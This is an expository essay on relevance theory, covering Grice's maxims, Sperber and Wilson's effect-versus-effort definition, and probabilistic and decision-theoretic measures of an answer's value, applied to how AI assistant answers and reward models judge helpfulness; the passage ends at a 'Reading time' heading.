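# What counts as a helpful answer under relevance theory

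## Relevance theory in brief

Relevance theory is an account of how people understand what others say and write. Dan Sperber, a French social scientist, and Deirdre Wilson, a British linguist, began work on it in the 1970s. Its main text is their book *Relevance* (1986; second edition 1995). The theory belongs to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how hearers get from the meanings of words to what a speaker meant. The theory's central idea is that an utterance is worth attending to for the difference it makes to the hearer's picture of the world, weighed against the mental effort of processing it.

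Words alone rarely settle what someone means. Suppose Peter offers Mary coffee and she answers that it would keep her awake. In most circumstances she is declining, though she doesn't say so. Peter has to infer the refusal from her words, his belief that she wants to sleep tonight, and an expectation about how people answer questions. Sperber and Wilson set out to explain what that expectation is. The philosopher Paul Grice had already posed the problem, and they kept about half of his solution.

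### Grice's maxims and the case against them

In lectures at Harvard in 1967, Grice argued that conversation is to some degree cooperative. Speakers follow what he called the Cooperative Principle by contributing what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. He spelled this out in maxims under four headings.

- Quantity: be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more informative than that.
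- Quality: try to say what is true, so do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

Hearers expect all this and reason from it. In one of Grice's examples, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a driver who is low on petrol hears that there is a station around the corner. The remark would be true even if the station were shut, but it would then be pointless, so the driver concludes that the speaker has reason to think it is open. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature.

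The maxims look like a definition of a helpful answer as one that is informative, true, relevant and clear. Sperber and Wilson agreed with Grice that utterances raise expectations and that hearers use them, but they objected to his list of maxims, partly because it doesn't define key terms, such as how much information an exchange "requires" or what makes a remark relevant. Grice himself stressed how vague his notion of relevance was, as Sperber (2020) recalls in *Notes on relevance theory*. In the coffee example, Peter knows that Mary's eyes are open when she is awake, so he could validly infer that coffee would keep her eyes open. That is obviously not her point, because it is irrelevant, but this explanation relies on an intuition about relevance, which is what needed explaining. Sperber and Wilson add that once we know which interpretation a hearer chose, we can always construct an argument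 from the maxims to it, and nobody has shown that an equally good argument was unavailable for some interpretation the hearer never considered.

Another question is where Grice's maxims come from. He listed nine, and a theorist who finds a new regularity can always add a tenth. In *Outline of Relevance Theory*, Wilson and Sperber ask whether the maxims hold in every culture and whether fewer would be enough.

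They also think that the maxim of truthfulness misdescribes ordinary talk. In their example, Peter asks how far Nottingham is from London, and Mary believes it is 118 miles. If she says "120 miles", she says something she believes is strictly false. But Peter drives at about 60 miles an hour and wants to know when to leave for dinner. He would allow about two hours with either figure, so the less accurate answer is better because it makes the sum easier.

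Sperber and Wilson suspected early on that all of Grice's maxims reduce to relevance, if relevance is properly defined. Roughly, informativeness becomes a matter of an utterance's effects on its hearer, while brevity and clarity become ways of reducing the hearer's effort. Truth still limits which effects are worth having.

### The definition of relevance

In relevance theory, relevance is always relative to a particular person at a particular time. An input can be a sentence, a sight, a smell or a memory. It is relevant if processing it together with available background assumptions (the context) gives the person a positive cognitive effect, meaning a worthwhile change in beliefs. For example, someone wakes up thinking "if it's raining, I'll stay at home", looks out of the window and sees rain. They conclude "I'll stay at home", which follows from the plan and the rain together but from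 neither alone. The perception, memory and inference needed to reach that conclusion make up the processing effort.

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, define degrees of relevance with two conditions. Both begin with the words "other things being equal".

- The greater the positive cognitive effects a person gets from processing an input, the more relevant it is to that person at that time.
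- The more processing effort the person spends on it, the less relevant it is.

In their example, Mary is going to a dinner party. She doesn't like most meat, and chicken gives her an allergic reaction, so she phones the host beforehand to ask what he is cooking. He could truthfully give any of three answers: "We are serving meat", "We are serving chicken", or "Either we are serving chicken or (72 – 26) is not 46".

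All three answers are relevant to Mary. "Chicken" is more relevant than "meat" because it has greater effects. Chicken is meat, so she can conclude from "chicken" everything she could from "meat", for instance that she may not enjoy the main course. She also learns that the dish could make her ill and that she had better ask for something else. "Chicken" is more relevant than the third answer because it takes less effort to process. To understand the third answer, Mary has to work out that 72 minus 26 is 46, which makes the second half false, so the first half must be true if the whole is true. She then reaches the same conclusions as she would from "chicken".

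Wilson and Sperber generalise that when two inputs take similar effort, the one with greater effects is more relevant, and when their effects are similar, the one that takes less effort is more relevant. They admit that the example is artificial, and it is also convenient, because each comparison holds one factor roughly constant. They do not compare "meat" with the arithmetical answer, which would give Mary more effect but take more effort. A guest with an allergy would surely think the subtraction worth doing. But that does not follow from the definition alone, because both factors now differ, and Wilson and Sperber keep relevance comparative and put no numbers on either factor. Most real decisions about whether to add another paragraph to an answer involve this kind of trade-off between effect and effort.

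### Two principles

Relevance theory uses this definition in two general claims. The first, the cognitive principle of relevance, is that people tend to direct their attention and effort to whatever will be most relevant to them. Wilson and Sperber argue that constant evolutionary selection for efficiency has led human perception, memory and inference to automatically favour whatever promises the most effect for the effort. For example, most of us notice the sound of breaking glass nearby, and we attend to it more closely when the glass might be our own. Critics have objected that the claim is too general to be falsified. Wilson (2016), in *Relevance Theory*, replies by listing evidence that would refute it, such as a finding that people systematically attend to whatever is easy to process, regardless of the effects they expect from it.

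The second claim, the communicative principle, is that every utterance conveys a presumption of its own optimal relevance. A speaker needs the hearer's attention, and people attend to what seems relevant, so openly addressing someone implies that the message will be worth the effort. The presumption can be false, but even bores and liars convey it, because they too want their audience to think them worth hearing. The principle also applies to communication without words. If you notice a friend's empty glass, you may conclude that the friend might like another drink. If the friend waves the glass at you, you can conclude that the friend *would* like one, because a weaker message would hardly have justified the waving.

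Optimal relevance has two clauses:

- (a) the utterance has enough relevance to repay the effort that the audience spends on processing it;
- (b) nothing else that the communicator was willing and able to produce would have been more relevant.

Clause (a) sets a minimum level of relevance, which varies with the situation. Sperber and Wilson note that friends chatting in a pub after work are content with a little relevance, while members of a seminar come ready to work hard and expect a lot of relevance in return.

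Clause (b) lets the hearer expect more than the minimum. In 1986 it covered only effort, so a speaker with a given message would choose the stimulus that was easiest to process. The 1995 edition extended it to effects, using an example that bears on how long an answer should be. Mary wants Peter to know that she will be out from four to six. She can say only that, add that she will be at the Joneses', or also add that she is going there to discuss the next meeting. Each addition takes Peter more effort to process. If he does not care where she is going, the shortest version is the most relevant to him. If he cares where but not why, the middle one is, and if he cares about both, the longest is. Choosing the most relevant version serves Mary's own purpose, whether or not she is kind, because Peter is most likely to attend to it and remember it.

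The words "willing and able" allow for the possibility that Mary lacks a piece of information, fails to think of the best phrasing, or prefers to keep something to herself. On Grice's account, a speaker who gives too little information can imply that she is unable to give more, but not that she is unwilling, because unwillingness breaks the Cooperative Principle on which every implicature depends. Sperber and Wilson allow her to imply either. Wilson therefore insists that hearers are entitled to expect optimal rather than maximal relevance, though she grants that "helpful speakers" may aim at the maximum if their audience wants it. Optimal relevance thus differs from helpfulness, since an utterance can be optimally relevant even though the speaker could have told the hearer something more useful and preferred not to.

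### How a hearer arrives at the meaning

Wilson and Sperber use the presumption of optimal relevance to derive a procedure for understanding utterances. The hearer follows a path of least effort, trying out interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stops when one meets his expectations of relevance (or when he abandons those expectations).

In another of their examples, Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her. She says no, he forgot to go to the bank. After the "no", Peter expects an explanation, because that would be most relevant to him. "He" could be any man, and "bank" could be the edge of a river, but the reading that occurs to Peter first is that John forgot to visit the kind of bank that holds money. Together with the everyday assumption that people who forget to do this may be short of cash, this reading explains the unpaid debt, so Peter stops there.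 His expectation about the point of the sentence helped him work out what its words meant; he didn't decode the sentence first and then look for its point.

The philosophers Kent Bach and Wayne Davis have objected that a hearer who wants the most relevant interpretation can never be sure of having found it, since a little more thought might always turn up a richer one. Wilson answers that hearers need only an interpretation on which the utterance satisfies the presumption of optimal relevance, not the most relevant one. Clause (b) makes the first such interpretation the best guess at what the speaker meant, so the hearer can stop there. If someone says that George has a big cat, the hearer will think of a large domestic cat. It might be more interesting to learn that George keeps a tiger, but a speaker who meant a tiger could have said "tiger" and saved the hearer the effort of considering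 a pet cat first.

Under this procedure, hearers settle on the first interpretation that seems relevant enough, so the speaker has to choose words that bring the intended one to mind first. If she misjudges this, the hearer can follow the procedure correctly and still misunderstand her.

### Training an assistant

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text and becomes an assistant partly through further training on judgments of which answers are better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same query and choose the one they prefer, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Because human judgments are expensive, developers use a limited number of them to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. They then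 train the language model to produce answers that score well, using the reward model in place of human judges, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes. This practice is still current, as Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the training text.

A preference comparison records which answer won but not why. Under relevance theory, one possible reason is that the better answer gives its reader more worthwhile conclusions for less effort. Sperber and Wilson proposed the theory to describe how people communicate, not to set a standard for anyone to meet. Can the trade-off between effects and effort still serve as a principled target for the helpfulness of AI assistants? How far does it agree with what reward models score highly and with the length and detail that people prefer?

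## Cognitive effects: what a reader gains from an answer

At a quarter to six, a commuter still in the office asks a travel assistant whether the 5:40 train has left. The assistant answers, "No, it's running half an hour late." Wilson and Sperber use a late train to introduce four kinds of change that an input can make to someone's beliefs, and this commuter could get all four from the assistant's answer.

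- Contextual implication: the station is ten minutes away, so the commuter can still catch the train. This follows from the answer and the length of the walk together, but from neither alone.
- Strengthening: the commuter already suspected that the service was getting worse, and is now surer of it.
- Revision: the commuter had planned to take the 6:40 and be home by half past seven, and now expects to be home by seven.
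- Abandonment: the commuter had assumed that the train was gone, and drops that assumption.

Wilson and Sperber consider contextual implication the most important type of cognitive effect. One implication can lead to another by combining with something else the person knows. If the commuter knows the ticket is valid only on the 5:40, "I can still catch it" leads to "I don't need a new ticket".

What a reader gains from an answer depends on what they believed beforehand. Told that a train is late, someone waiting at its destination learns that there is time for a coffee, while someone who has just read about the delay on the departure board learns nothing. The length of the delay also matters. Wilson and Sperber point out that a train one minute late may make little worthwhile difference, while a train half an hour late can lead a person to reorganise their day.

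Benz (2004) gives a more extreme case in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*. Someone in Amsterdam asks where to buy an Italian newspaper and hears that a man named van den Berg delivered the newspapers this morning. The reply would baffle most people. But if the asker knows which shops van den Berg supplies with Italian papers, it answers the question completely, though nobody could tell that from the reply alone.

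### True and worth having

Only positive cognitive effects count towards relevance, and a true conclusion is the standard example. A false conclusion is still a cognitive effect, but not a positive one. *Conversational Implicatures* (2025), which models relevance theory with probabilities, also treats giving up an assumption as an improvement if the assumption was false.

The condition applies to the conclusions a reader draws, which can be true even if the sentence is false. Mary's "120 miles" was strictly false, but it gave Peter the right time to leave for dinner. A true sentence can also mislead. If the 5:40 is running late and will leave from a different station, the assistant's answer is true, but the commuter who runs to the usual platform has drawn a false conclusion from it.

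This commuter is just as pleased when reading the answer as one who goes on to catch the train. People can therefore approve of false answers that please them, so their approval is only weak evidence of a positive effect.

Wilson and Sperber say that true conclusions must also matter to the person, for instance by answering a question they had in mind, improving their knowledge of a topic, settling a doubt, confirming a suspicion or correcting a mistaken impression. The commuter can correctly conclude that the train is not running forty minutes late, but this hardly counts as a gain. The list is broad and offers little help in measuring the gain, and Wilson and Sperber doubt that a full measure is possible. They argue that one can count implications but probably not put a number on how strong each one is. They add that people can often judge which of two things is heavier or further away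 without using units, and they expect judgments of relevance to work in the same way.

### Measuring a change of belief

Other researchers have tried to measure the gain, mostly by starting from the narrower idea of relevance to a particular question. In an influential model by the linguist Craige Roberts, an assertion is relevant if it rules out at least one possible answer to the question under discussion. Warstadt and Agha (2022) argue in *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse* that this definition excludes too much. If you ask whether it is going to rain, "It's cloudy" is clearly relevant, even though it rules out neither yes nor no. It is more relevant than "It rained last week" and less relevant than "The forecast predicted rain". These replies differ in how likely they make rain seem. Warstadt and Agha therefore describe the asker's beliefs as a probability for each possible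 answer, before and after the reply, and compare two measures of the difference.

Entropy reduction is the amount of uncertainty that a reply removes. Learning that something with probability p has happened gives you −log₂ p bits of information, which is 1 bit for an event with a 50% chance and about 6.6 bits for an event with a 1% chance. The entropy of a question Q is the average of this quantity over its possible answers q, weighted by their probabilities:

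H(Q) = −Σ p(q) log₂ p(q)

For a yes/no question, entropy is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0.47 bits when one has a 10% chance. Entropy reduction is the entropy before the reply minus the entropy after it.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. If p(q) is the probability of an answer before the reply a, and p(q|a) is its probability afterwards, then:

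KL = Σ p(q|a) log₂ [p(q|a) / p(q)]

This is the average extra surprise you would have if you kept your old probabilities when the new ones were correct. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and it has no upper limit.

Warstadt and Agha illustrate both measures with a race between two horses, Admiral and Barney. The question is whether Admiral will win, and the announcer gives the replies. The values below are in bits.

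| Announcement | Admiral's chance before | Admiral's chance after | Entropy reduction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral takes a huge lead in the last lap | 50% | 99% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Today's sponsor is Nike | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Barney catches up and it's a photo finish | 99% | 50% | −0.92 | 2.33 |
| Barney takes a 50-metre lead | 80% | 20% | 0 | 1.20 |
| Admiral wins | 80% | 100% | 0.72 | 0.32 |

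The main fault of entropy reduction is that it can be zero even when the listener's expectation reverses, as it does with Barney's 50-metre lead. Before the announcement, the entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits. The announcement swaps the two probabilities, so the entropy stays the same. The listener now expects the other horse to win but is exactly as unsure as before. In relevance theory this would be a large revision. The photo finish is a worse case, because the listener gives up a near-certainty and entropy reduction is negative.

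KL divergence deals well with both cases. For Barney's lead it is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2), which is −0.4 + 1.6, or 1.2 bits. It does badly on "Admiral wins". That is the only announcement that settles the question, but it has a lower KL divergence than anything except the name of the sponsor, because the listener largely expected it. (Warstadt and Agha rescale KL divergence to run from 0 to 1, which leaves the order unchanged. They call the rescaled version KL utility.)

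KL divergence also depends on direction, so going from 99% to 50% counts for much more than going from 50% to 99%. Hartzell (2025), in *Representing Relevance*, removes this asymmetry by adding the divergences in the two directions. Hartzell sets out six conditions that a measure of relevance to a person should meet and proves that only this symmetrised version meets them all. It gives 3.25 bits for both Admiral's huge lead and the photo finish. For "Admiral wins" it is infinite, as it is for any reply that rules out a possible answer. The reply that settles the question therefore ranks highest, but a reply that ruled out just one of twenty possible answers would rank equally high.

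Hartzell remarks that the measure could be applied to the information an utterance conveys, which is central to Sperber and Wilson's theory. However, it would measure cognitive effects in general, not specifically positive ones. It uses only the probabilities before and after the utterance. Hartzell deliberately leaves open how the person got from one to the other, because real people do not always reason well. An unjustified inference therefore counts as much as a sound one if it produces the same change in probabilities. Neither entropy reduction nor KL divergence depends on whether the information is true. If the announcer has mixed up the horses and Barney is not in front, the false report still shifts a trusting listener's beliefs by 1.2 bits.

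### What people rated as helpful

Warstadt and Agha then tested whether either measure predicts which replies people find helpful. They wrote 150 short dialogues based on ten yes/no questions. Each question had five possible replies and three background stories, one that made "yes" likely, one that made "no" likely and one that favoured neither. In one set, you are a burglar who has been watching a house, and you ask your accomplice whether anyone is inside. The accomplice might answer that the whole family is in there, that he heard voices, that there's a light on, "If there are cars in the driveway", or that the house has two entrances.

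Separate groups of participants rated how likely "yes" was before the reply, how likely it was after the reply, and how helpful the reply was. Three people gave each rating on a slider from 0 to 1. Warstadt and Agha kept data from about a hundred participants who passed their attention and comprehension checks. They then removed 32 dialogues on which raters disagreed widely, leaving 118.

KL utility predicted helpfulness only slightly better than entropy reduction, though the researchers had expected a clear difference. Its rank correlation with helpfulness was 0.37, against 0.34 for entropy reduction. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the replies in the same order as the raters, and 0 would mean no relation.) Two cruder measures, included only as baselines, did better. The difference between the prior and posterior probability had a correlation of 0.54, and the posterior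 probability alone had 0.57.

The posterior's success is partly due to the study's design. Warstadt and Agha wrote every reply either to make "yes" more likely or to leave its probability unchanged, so a high final belief in "yes" usually meant that the reply was strong. They did not test replies that argued for "no". In a balanced set, a low posterior would often come from an equally useful reply, and the correlation would presumably drop.

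Individual dialogues are more informative than the overall correlations, and some of them support KL divergence. In one, the burglar believes that the family has gone on holiday. Raters put the chance that someone was in the house at 12%, and hearing about the voices raised it to 60%. That reply makes the burglar much less certain, with an entropy reduction of −0.43 bits. Raters still gave it 0.96 for helpfulness, so an answer can evidently be good even when it increases a person's doubt.

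Other results are hard to reconcile with any measure of change. The type of reply accounted for 78% of the variation in helpfulness and the type of background story for 0.2%, so it made almost no difference whether the story had already led the reader to expect the answer. At first sight this is also a problem for relevance theory, because under that theory the effects of a reply depend on what the person already believes.

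### Why confirming a suspicion helps

The problem is clearest when a reply confirms what the reader already suspected. Tony has given Ethan, who loves cooking, a birthday present shaped like a large hardcover book. Asked whether it was a cookbook, raters put the chance at 72%. After learning that Tony had asked about cookbook recommendations the other day, they raised it to 81%. This is a small change, with a KL utility of 0.07, but the reply scored 0.94 for helpfulness. When the reply was instead that Ethan's sister had given him fuzzy socks, the estimate also barely moved but helpfulness was zero, so the size of the shift cannot explain the difference in helpfulness.

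Relevance theory predicts that the cookbook reply is worth something, because strengthening is one of its types of effect and confirming a suspicion is on Wilson and Sperber's list of things that matter to people. But it does not predict a score close to the maximum. If strengthening is just a rise in confidence, then a rise of nine percentage points is a small effect.

A supporter of the theory could argue that the rest of the gain comes from what the stronger belief makes possible. People asking a question are usually not sure enough to rely on their guess. With a bit more evidence, they may be willing to act on it, for instance by buying Ethan an apron to go with the book, and so draw conclusions they had been holding back. The gain would then consist mostly of new implications. This is plausible for replies that settle the matter, such as the news that Adam got the part he auditioned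 for, which took raters from 71% to 99% and scored a perfect 1. It is less convincing for a move from 72% to 81%.

Warstadt and Agha suggest a different explanation, that people can be more or less sure of their own probabilities. Before the reply, the 72% is based on the shape of a parcel. Afterwards, the 81% is based partly on something Tony did, and the reader may feel surer of it even though the number is similar. They see the same pattern when someone asks whether Maria is from Madrid and learns that she is from either Madrid or Moscow. The estimate rises only from 34% to 50%, but raters gave the reply 0.70. Strengthening could naturally include this kind of confidence, but a single probability cannot represent it. Warstadt and Agha planned to collect confidence ratings next.

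The participants were imagining themselves in a story and had no real question of their own, so they may instead have rated how well a reply bore on the question, not how much they gained from it. That would explain why the background story made so little difference, but it would also make the experiment weaker evidence about readers' gains than it seems. The data are not enough to choose between these explanations, and strengthening explains the direction of the result better than its size.

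Confirming a reader's belief has a cognitive effect only if the reader has some doubt about it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) analyses a sentence that a language model wrote for a policy report. The sentence lists six areas, from hiring to criminal justice, and its message is that algorithmic systems raise questions about equity. Any reader already accepts this, so the sentence can hardly strengthen the belief.

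Another reply to the burglar is a problem for probability measures in general. "If there are two cars in the driveway, then someone is home" raised the estimate only from 30% to 44%, but scored 0.89. The reply is useful because the burglar now knows where to look. Relevance theory treats this as an ordinary contextual implication, but it concerns what to do next, which the probability of "yes" doesn't measure.

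### What an answer is worth to a decision

The burglar wants to know whether to break in, and people ask many questions to help them make such decisions. The philosopher Robert van Rooij proposed judging an answer by its value to the asker's decision, using tools that statisticians had developed for deciding when an experiment is worth running. Benz uses the example of the Italian newspaper to explain the proposal and its difficulties.

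The asker can go to the station or to a shop called the Palace. Finding a newspaper is worth 1 and not finding one is worth 0, so the expected utility of going to a place is the probability that it has a newspaper. That probability is 2/3 for the station and 1/3 for the Palace, and the two are independent. Without an answer, the asker will go to the station.

Van Rooij's original measure, the sample value of information, compares the best action in the light of an answer A with the action a* that the asker would have taken anyway:

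SVI(A) = max EU(a|A) − EU(a*|A)

If the answer is that the Palace has Italian newspapers, going there is certain to succeed, while the station still offers a 2/3 chance, so the answer is worth 1/3. If the answer is that the station has them, the asker goes to the station as planned, and the answer is worth nothing. Benz finds this unintuitive, since both are good answers. The same formula makes a test drilling worthless to an oil company if it confirms that the company has picked the right site. Giving confirmation no value is hard to reconcile with the ratings that Warstadt and Agha later collected.

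Van Rooij replaced the formula with another, the utility value, which compares the asker's best prospects after the answer with their best prospects before it:

UV(A) = max EU(a|A) − max EU(a)

Both answers are now worth 1 − 2/3, or 1/3, so confirmation has value. But bad news can have a negative value even when it is useful. "There are none at the station" saves the asker a wasted trip, but it is worth −1/3 because it lowers their best prospects from 2/3 to 1/3. Ignoring the minus sign would fix that case.

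It would not fix misleading answers. Suppose a strike has disrupted deliveries, and the station is slightly more likely than the Palace to have Italian newspapers. The person answering knows that the Palace received British newspapers but no Italian ones. Everyone knows that a shop with foreign newspapers is much more likely to have Italian ones. The answer "The Palace has received foreign newspapers" is then true, and it has a high utility value because it greatly raises the asker's hopes. But it sends the asker to a shop that has no Italian newspapers.

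Benz argues that these formulas fail because they use only the asker's beliefs. In his alternative, the answerer considers each answer they believe to be true, predicts what the asker would do on hearing it, and uses their own knowledge to judge how well that action would turn out. They then give the answer that leads to the best result. In the strike example, mentioning the foreign newspapers would lead the asker to the Palace, which the answerer knows is a mistake, so it is better to say nothing.

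Benz, in *On Relevance Scale Approaches*, proves more generally that no measure of relevance based only on the asker's decision problem can meet all four of the following requirements, which seem reasonable. A more specific answer should never be less relevant than a vaguer one, and answers leading to the same expected utilities should be equally relevant. Some relevant answer should exist whenever silence would lead the asker to a worse choice, and the measure should never recommend a misleading answer.

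This result fits well with relevance theory's truth condition. The sentence about foreign newspapers is true, but the answerer believes the conclusion that the Palace is the better choice is false, so the effect is not positive. The result also implies that someone scoring answers who knows no more than the asker cannot reliably tell a useful answer from a misleading one.

Decision value can differ greatly from the amount of information in an answer. With the original probabilities, the asker's uncertainty about which of the two places has Italian newspapers is 1.84 bits. "At the station" removes half of it and a complete list removes all of it, but the asker gets the same newspaper either way. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) proves a similar point about communication between language models. A model can learn a lot about its audience from a query, but the query is still worthless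 if the best message stays the same.

The decision-theoretic approach has little to offer when no decision depends on the answer. Benz's examples include where coral reefs grow and which animals have good hearing. If people ask such questions out of curiosity, they expect a complete answer and value it for the knowledge itself. Relevance theory covers these questions easily because it counts improving one's knowledge of a topic as a cognitive effect.

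Even when the person asking has a decision to make, someone has to work out what it is. Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins point out in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions* that a customer who asks for iced tea may be glad to hear about iced coffee. The question does not mention that. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes AI assistants that estimate how much new information would improve a decision before they ask the user for it. To make this estimate, an assistant needs probabilities for what the user might want. There are too many possibilities to list, and the probabilities a language model assigns to them often shift with typos or the length of the text.

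Several researchers have combined the two approaches. Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, model a speaker who cares about both the listener's beliefs and actions. Franke, in *What's a good question?*, also proposes mixing the two kinds of relevance. A mixture is closer to what Wilson and Sperber mean by a worthwhile difference, but it needs weights, and the right weights depend on whether the reader is curious or needs the answer in order to act.

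### Answers written by language models

The replies in Warstadt and Agha's experiment were single sentences written for it. He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing (2026) apply a form of entropy reduction to the much longer answers of language models in *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain*. Their program splits an answer into sentences and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It starts with equal uncertainty in every direction of the vector space and scores the answer by the total reduction in uncertainty. Each sentence reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, and reduces it more if the sentence is close in meaning to the question. A sentence that repeats an earlier one adds little to the score because little uncertainty remains in that direction.

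He and colleagues then checked how often raters preferred the higher-scoring of two conversations. Raters did so 84% of the time on MT-Bench and 66% on Chatbot Arena, which both use human votes, and 72% on UltraFeedback, which uses AI ratings. Guessing would give about 50%. Language models that rated the same conversations from 1 to 10 did about as well or somewhat worse, but He and colleagues counted tied ratings as errors, which put those models at a disadvantage. Similarity to the question was not enough to explain the result, since a version that only added up similarities, without accounting for repetition, agreed with clear majorities on MT-Bench 44.5% of the time.

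They also padded 100 answers and scored them using one of the smaller programs for making the vectors. When the padding was twice as long as the original answer, irrelevant text raised the score by about 0.5%, repeated text by about 2.5%, and new, relevant text by 105%. The score therefore responds to content, but it doesn't account for when a reader has heard enough, since every further relevant sentence can only raise it.

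He and colleagues built this model so that uncertainty can only fall, which keeps the calculation simple. It therefore cannot represent an answer that rightly makes someone less sure, like the voices in the house. The model's score is also only loosely connected to truth. When He and colleagues swapped a correct fact for a false one, such as the wrong capital city, the true version scored higher about 66% of the time with the standard settings. Other settings raised this to 93%. On UltraFeedback, the score matched ratings of helpfulness more closely than ratings of truthfulness and honesty.

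The score is also the same for every reader. He and colleagues say it is not meant to equal the change in a user's own beliefs, since users know things that never appear in the conversation. Its success is still consistent with Warstadt and Agha's finding that the reply mattered and the reader's prior belief hardly did. People who compare answers to someone else's question may simply reward relevant content, whether or not the person who asked already knew it.

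Using a language model as a stand-in for the reader would not easily solve this. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) examines how the probabilities that models report change when they receive new information, and notes that a model that starts at 100% cannot go higher. Any strengthening is then impossible to detect. A better test would use people's own questions and record what they believed, and how firmly, before and after they read the answer.

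## Processing effort: what an answer costs its reader

Van der Henst and Sperber (2004), in *Testing the cognitive and communicative principles of relevance*, illustrate processing effort with two ways a reliable friend could tell you when the next train to Bordeaux leaves. The friend could say that it leaves at 3:24 pm or that it leaves 36 minutes before 4 pm. You can draw the same conclusions from both replies, but the second makes you do a subtraction first.

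A reader may have to do four kinds of work to understand an answer: perception, memory, inference (which includes subtraction) and parsing. Wilson and Sperber mention parsing when they explain what is wrong with the arithmetical answer about the chicken.

- Perception: making out the words, which is harder in small type or in a wide table on a phone.
- Parsing: working out how the words fit together and which meanings they have. In "The football team gathered round their coach", the coach could be a trainer or a bus.
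- Retrieval: recalling the background assumptions that the answer relies on. Peter says he is tired, and Mary replies that the dessert is ready and she'll make an osso-bucco. He has to remember that osso-bucco is a main course before he can conclude that she is making the meal.
- Inference: getting from the words and the background to a conclusion, as with the 36 minutes.

An answer's length mostly affects the effort of perceiving and parsing it. Readers have to take in every extra word, so padding always adds effort. In a variant of Wilson and Sperber's rain example, a person learns that it's raining and there's grass on the lawn. The detail about the grass takes effort to process but changes nothing. The effort of retrieval and inference depends more on what an answer leaves out, so it can increase as the answer gets shorter.

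Sperber and Wilson count the effort that leads to an effect, but not the effort that results from having obtained one. Suppose you know that Susan has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and that doctors should warn couples against having children if both partners have it. You then hear either "Susan, who has thalassemia, is getting married to Bill" or "Bill, who has thalassemia, is getting married to Susan". The two sentences have the same words and structure, but only the second lets you conclude that this couple needs the warning. Registering that conclusion takes a little effort, which Sperber and Wilson ignore because nobody can obtain an effect without it. If such effort could cancel out the benefit, they argue, thinking would never be worthwhile. An answer is therefore no worse for giving its reader a lot to think about.

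### Short answers that cost more

In a real exchange that Sperber and Wilson use as an example, a volunteer asks a passer-by to buy a flag for the Royal National Lifeboat Institution, which rescues people at sea. The passer-by replies, "No thanks, I always spend my holidays with my sister in Birmingham." To see how this twelve-word reply explains the refusal, the volunteer has to supply five assumptions: Birmingham is inland, the Institution is a charity, buying a flag is a way of subscribing to it, people who holiday inland don't need lifeboats, and nobody can expect people to subscribe to a charity they don't need. A volunteer who doesn't know where Birmingham is will understand the refusal but not why the passer-by mentions holidays with a sister.

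An indirect answer can be worth the extra effort of understanding it. When Peter asks whether George is a good sailor and Mary says that all the English are good sailors, he has to add that George is English, but he also learns something about every other English person he knows. Wilson and Sperber think that a speaker who demands extra effort in this way encourages the hearer to look for extra effects. An indirect answer to a practical question usually has no such extra effects. Suppose a commuter asks an assistant whether their ticket is valid on the 6:40, and the assistant answers, "Only if it's flexible." If the commuter doesn't know what makes a ticket flexible, they have to ask again, wait and read a second answer. It would have been much less work to read one more sentence in the first answer, such as "If your ticket has a train time printed on it, it is valid for that train only."

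An answer can also leave its reader to decide whether to believe it. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation, because they depend so heavily on what others tell them. If an assistant gives a bare "yes" to a question that matters, a careful reader will look for confirmation elsewhere. It makes sense to include this checking when we compare two answers, because the reader cannot safely act on the "yes" until they have done it, even though the other website could be considered a separate input with its own effort and effects. Quoting the train company's rules would make the answer longer but could save the reader a search.

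Checking also complicates the idea that less effort is better. Low effort is a good sign only if the reader's trust is justified, because a reader who immediately believes a false answer makes little effort but gains nothing worth having.

### The same words for different readers

Mary could have given Peter an answer that took more effort to understand. If she had said she would make the speciality of the Capri restaurant, he would have had to recall first that the speciality is osso-bucco, and then that osso-bucco is a main course. Sperber and Wilson suggest that people store such knowledge in chunks, and can often reach one chunk only through another. A regular at the Capri could take both steps quickly, but someone who had never heard of the restaurant might never work out what she meant.

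A reader's expertise also affects how much effort an answer takes. A nurse who reads that a drug is a beta blocker recalls that it slows the heart and that people with asthma should usually avoid it. A patient may have to look the term up. Spelling out both facts saves the patient that search, but the nurse has to read two extra sentences and learns nothing from them. Educational psychologists have found a similar pattern in teaching, called the expertise reversal effect. Detailed guidance that helps beginners often stops helping people who know the material, and can even hinder them.

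Carl (2023), in *Empirical Translation Process Research*, notes that a text may be easy to translate when its original and new audiences share the same background, because the translator can follow the original wording closely. When their backgrounds differ, the translator has to work out which assumptions the new readers lack. The effort an answer requires therefore depends on the reader as well as the answer, and a single figure for it can only be an average across readers.

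### Ways of measuring effort

Sperber and Wilson are as doubtful about measuring effort as about measuring effects. One could measure a simple machine's effort by counting its elementary operations, but nobody knows what the elementary operations of human thought are. Sperber and Wilson also doubt that the mind counts its own steps, since counting would add to the work. Researchers therefore rely on proxies for effort.

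#### Reading time

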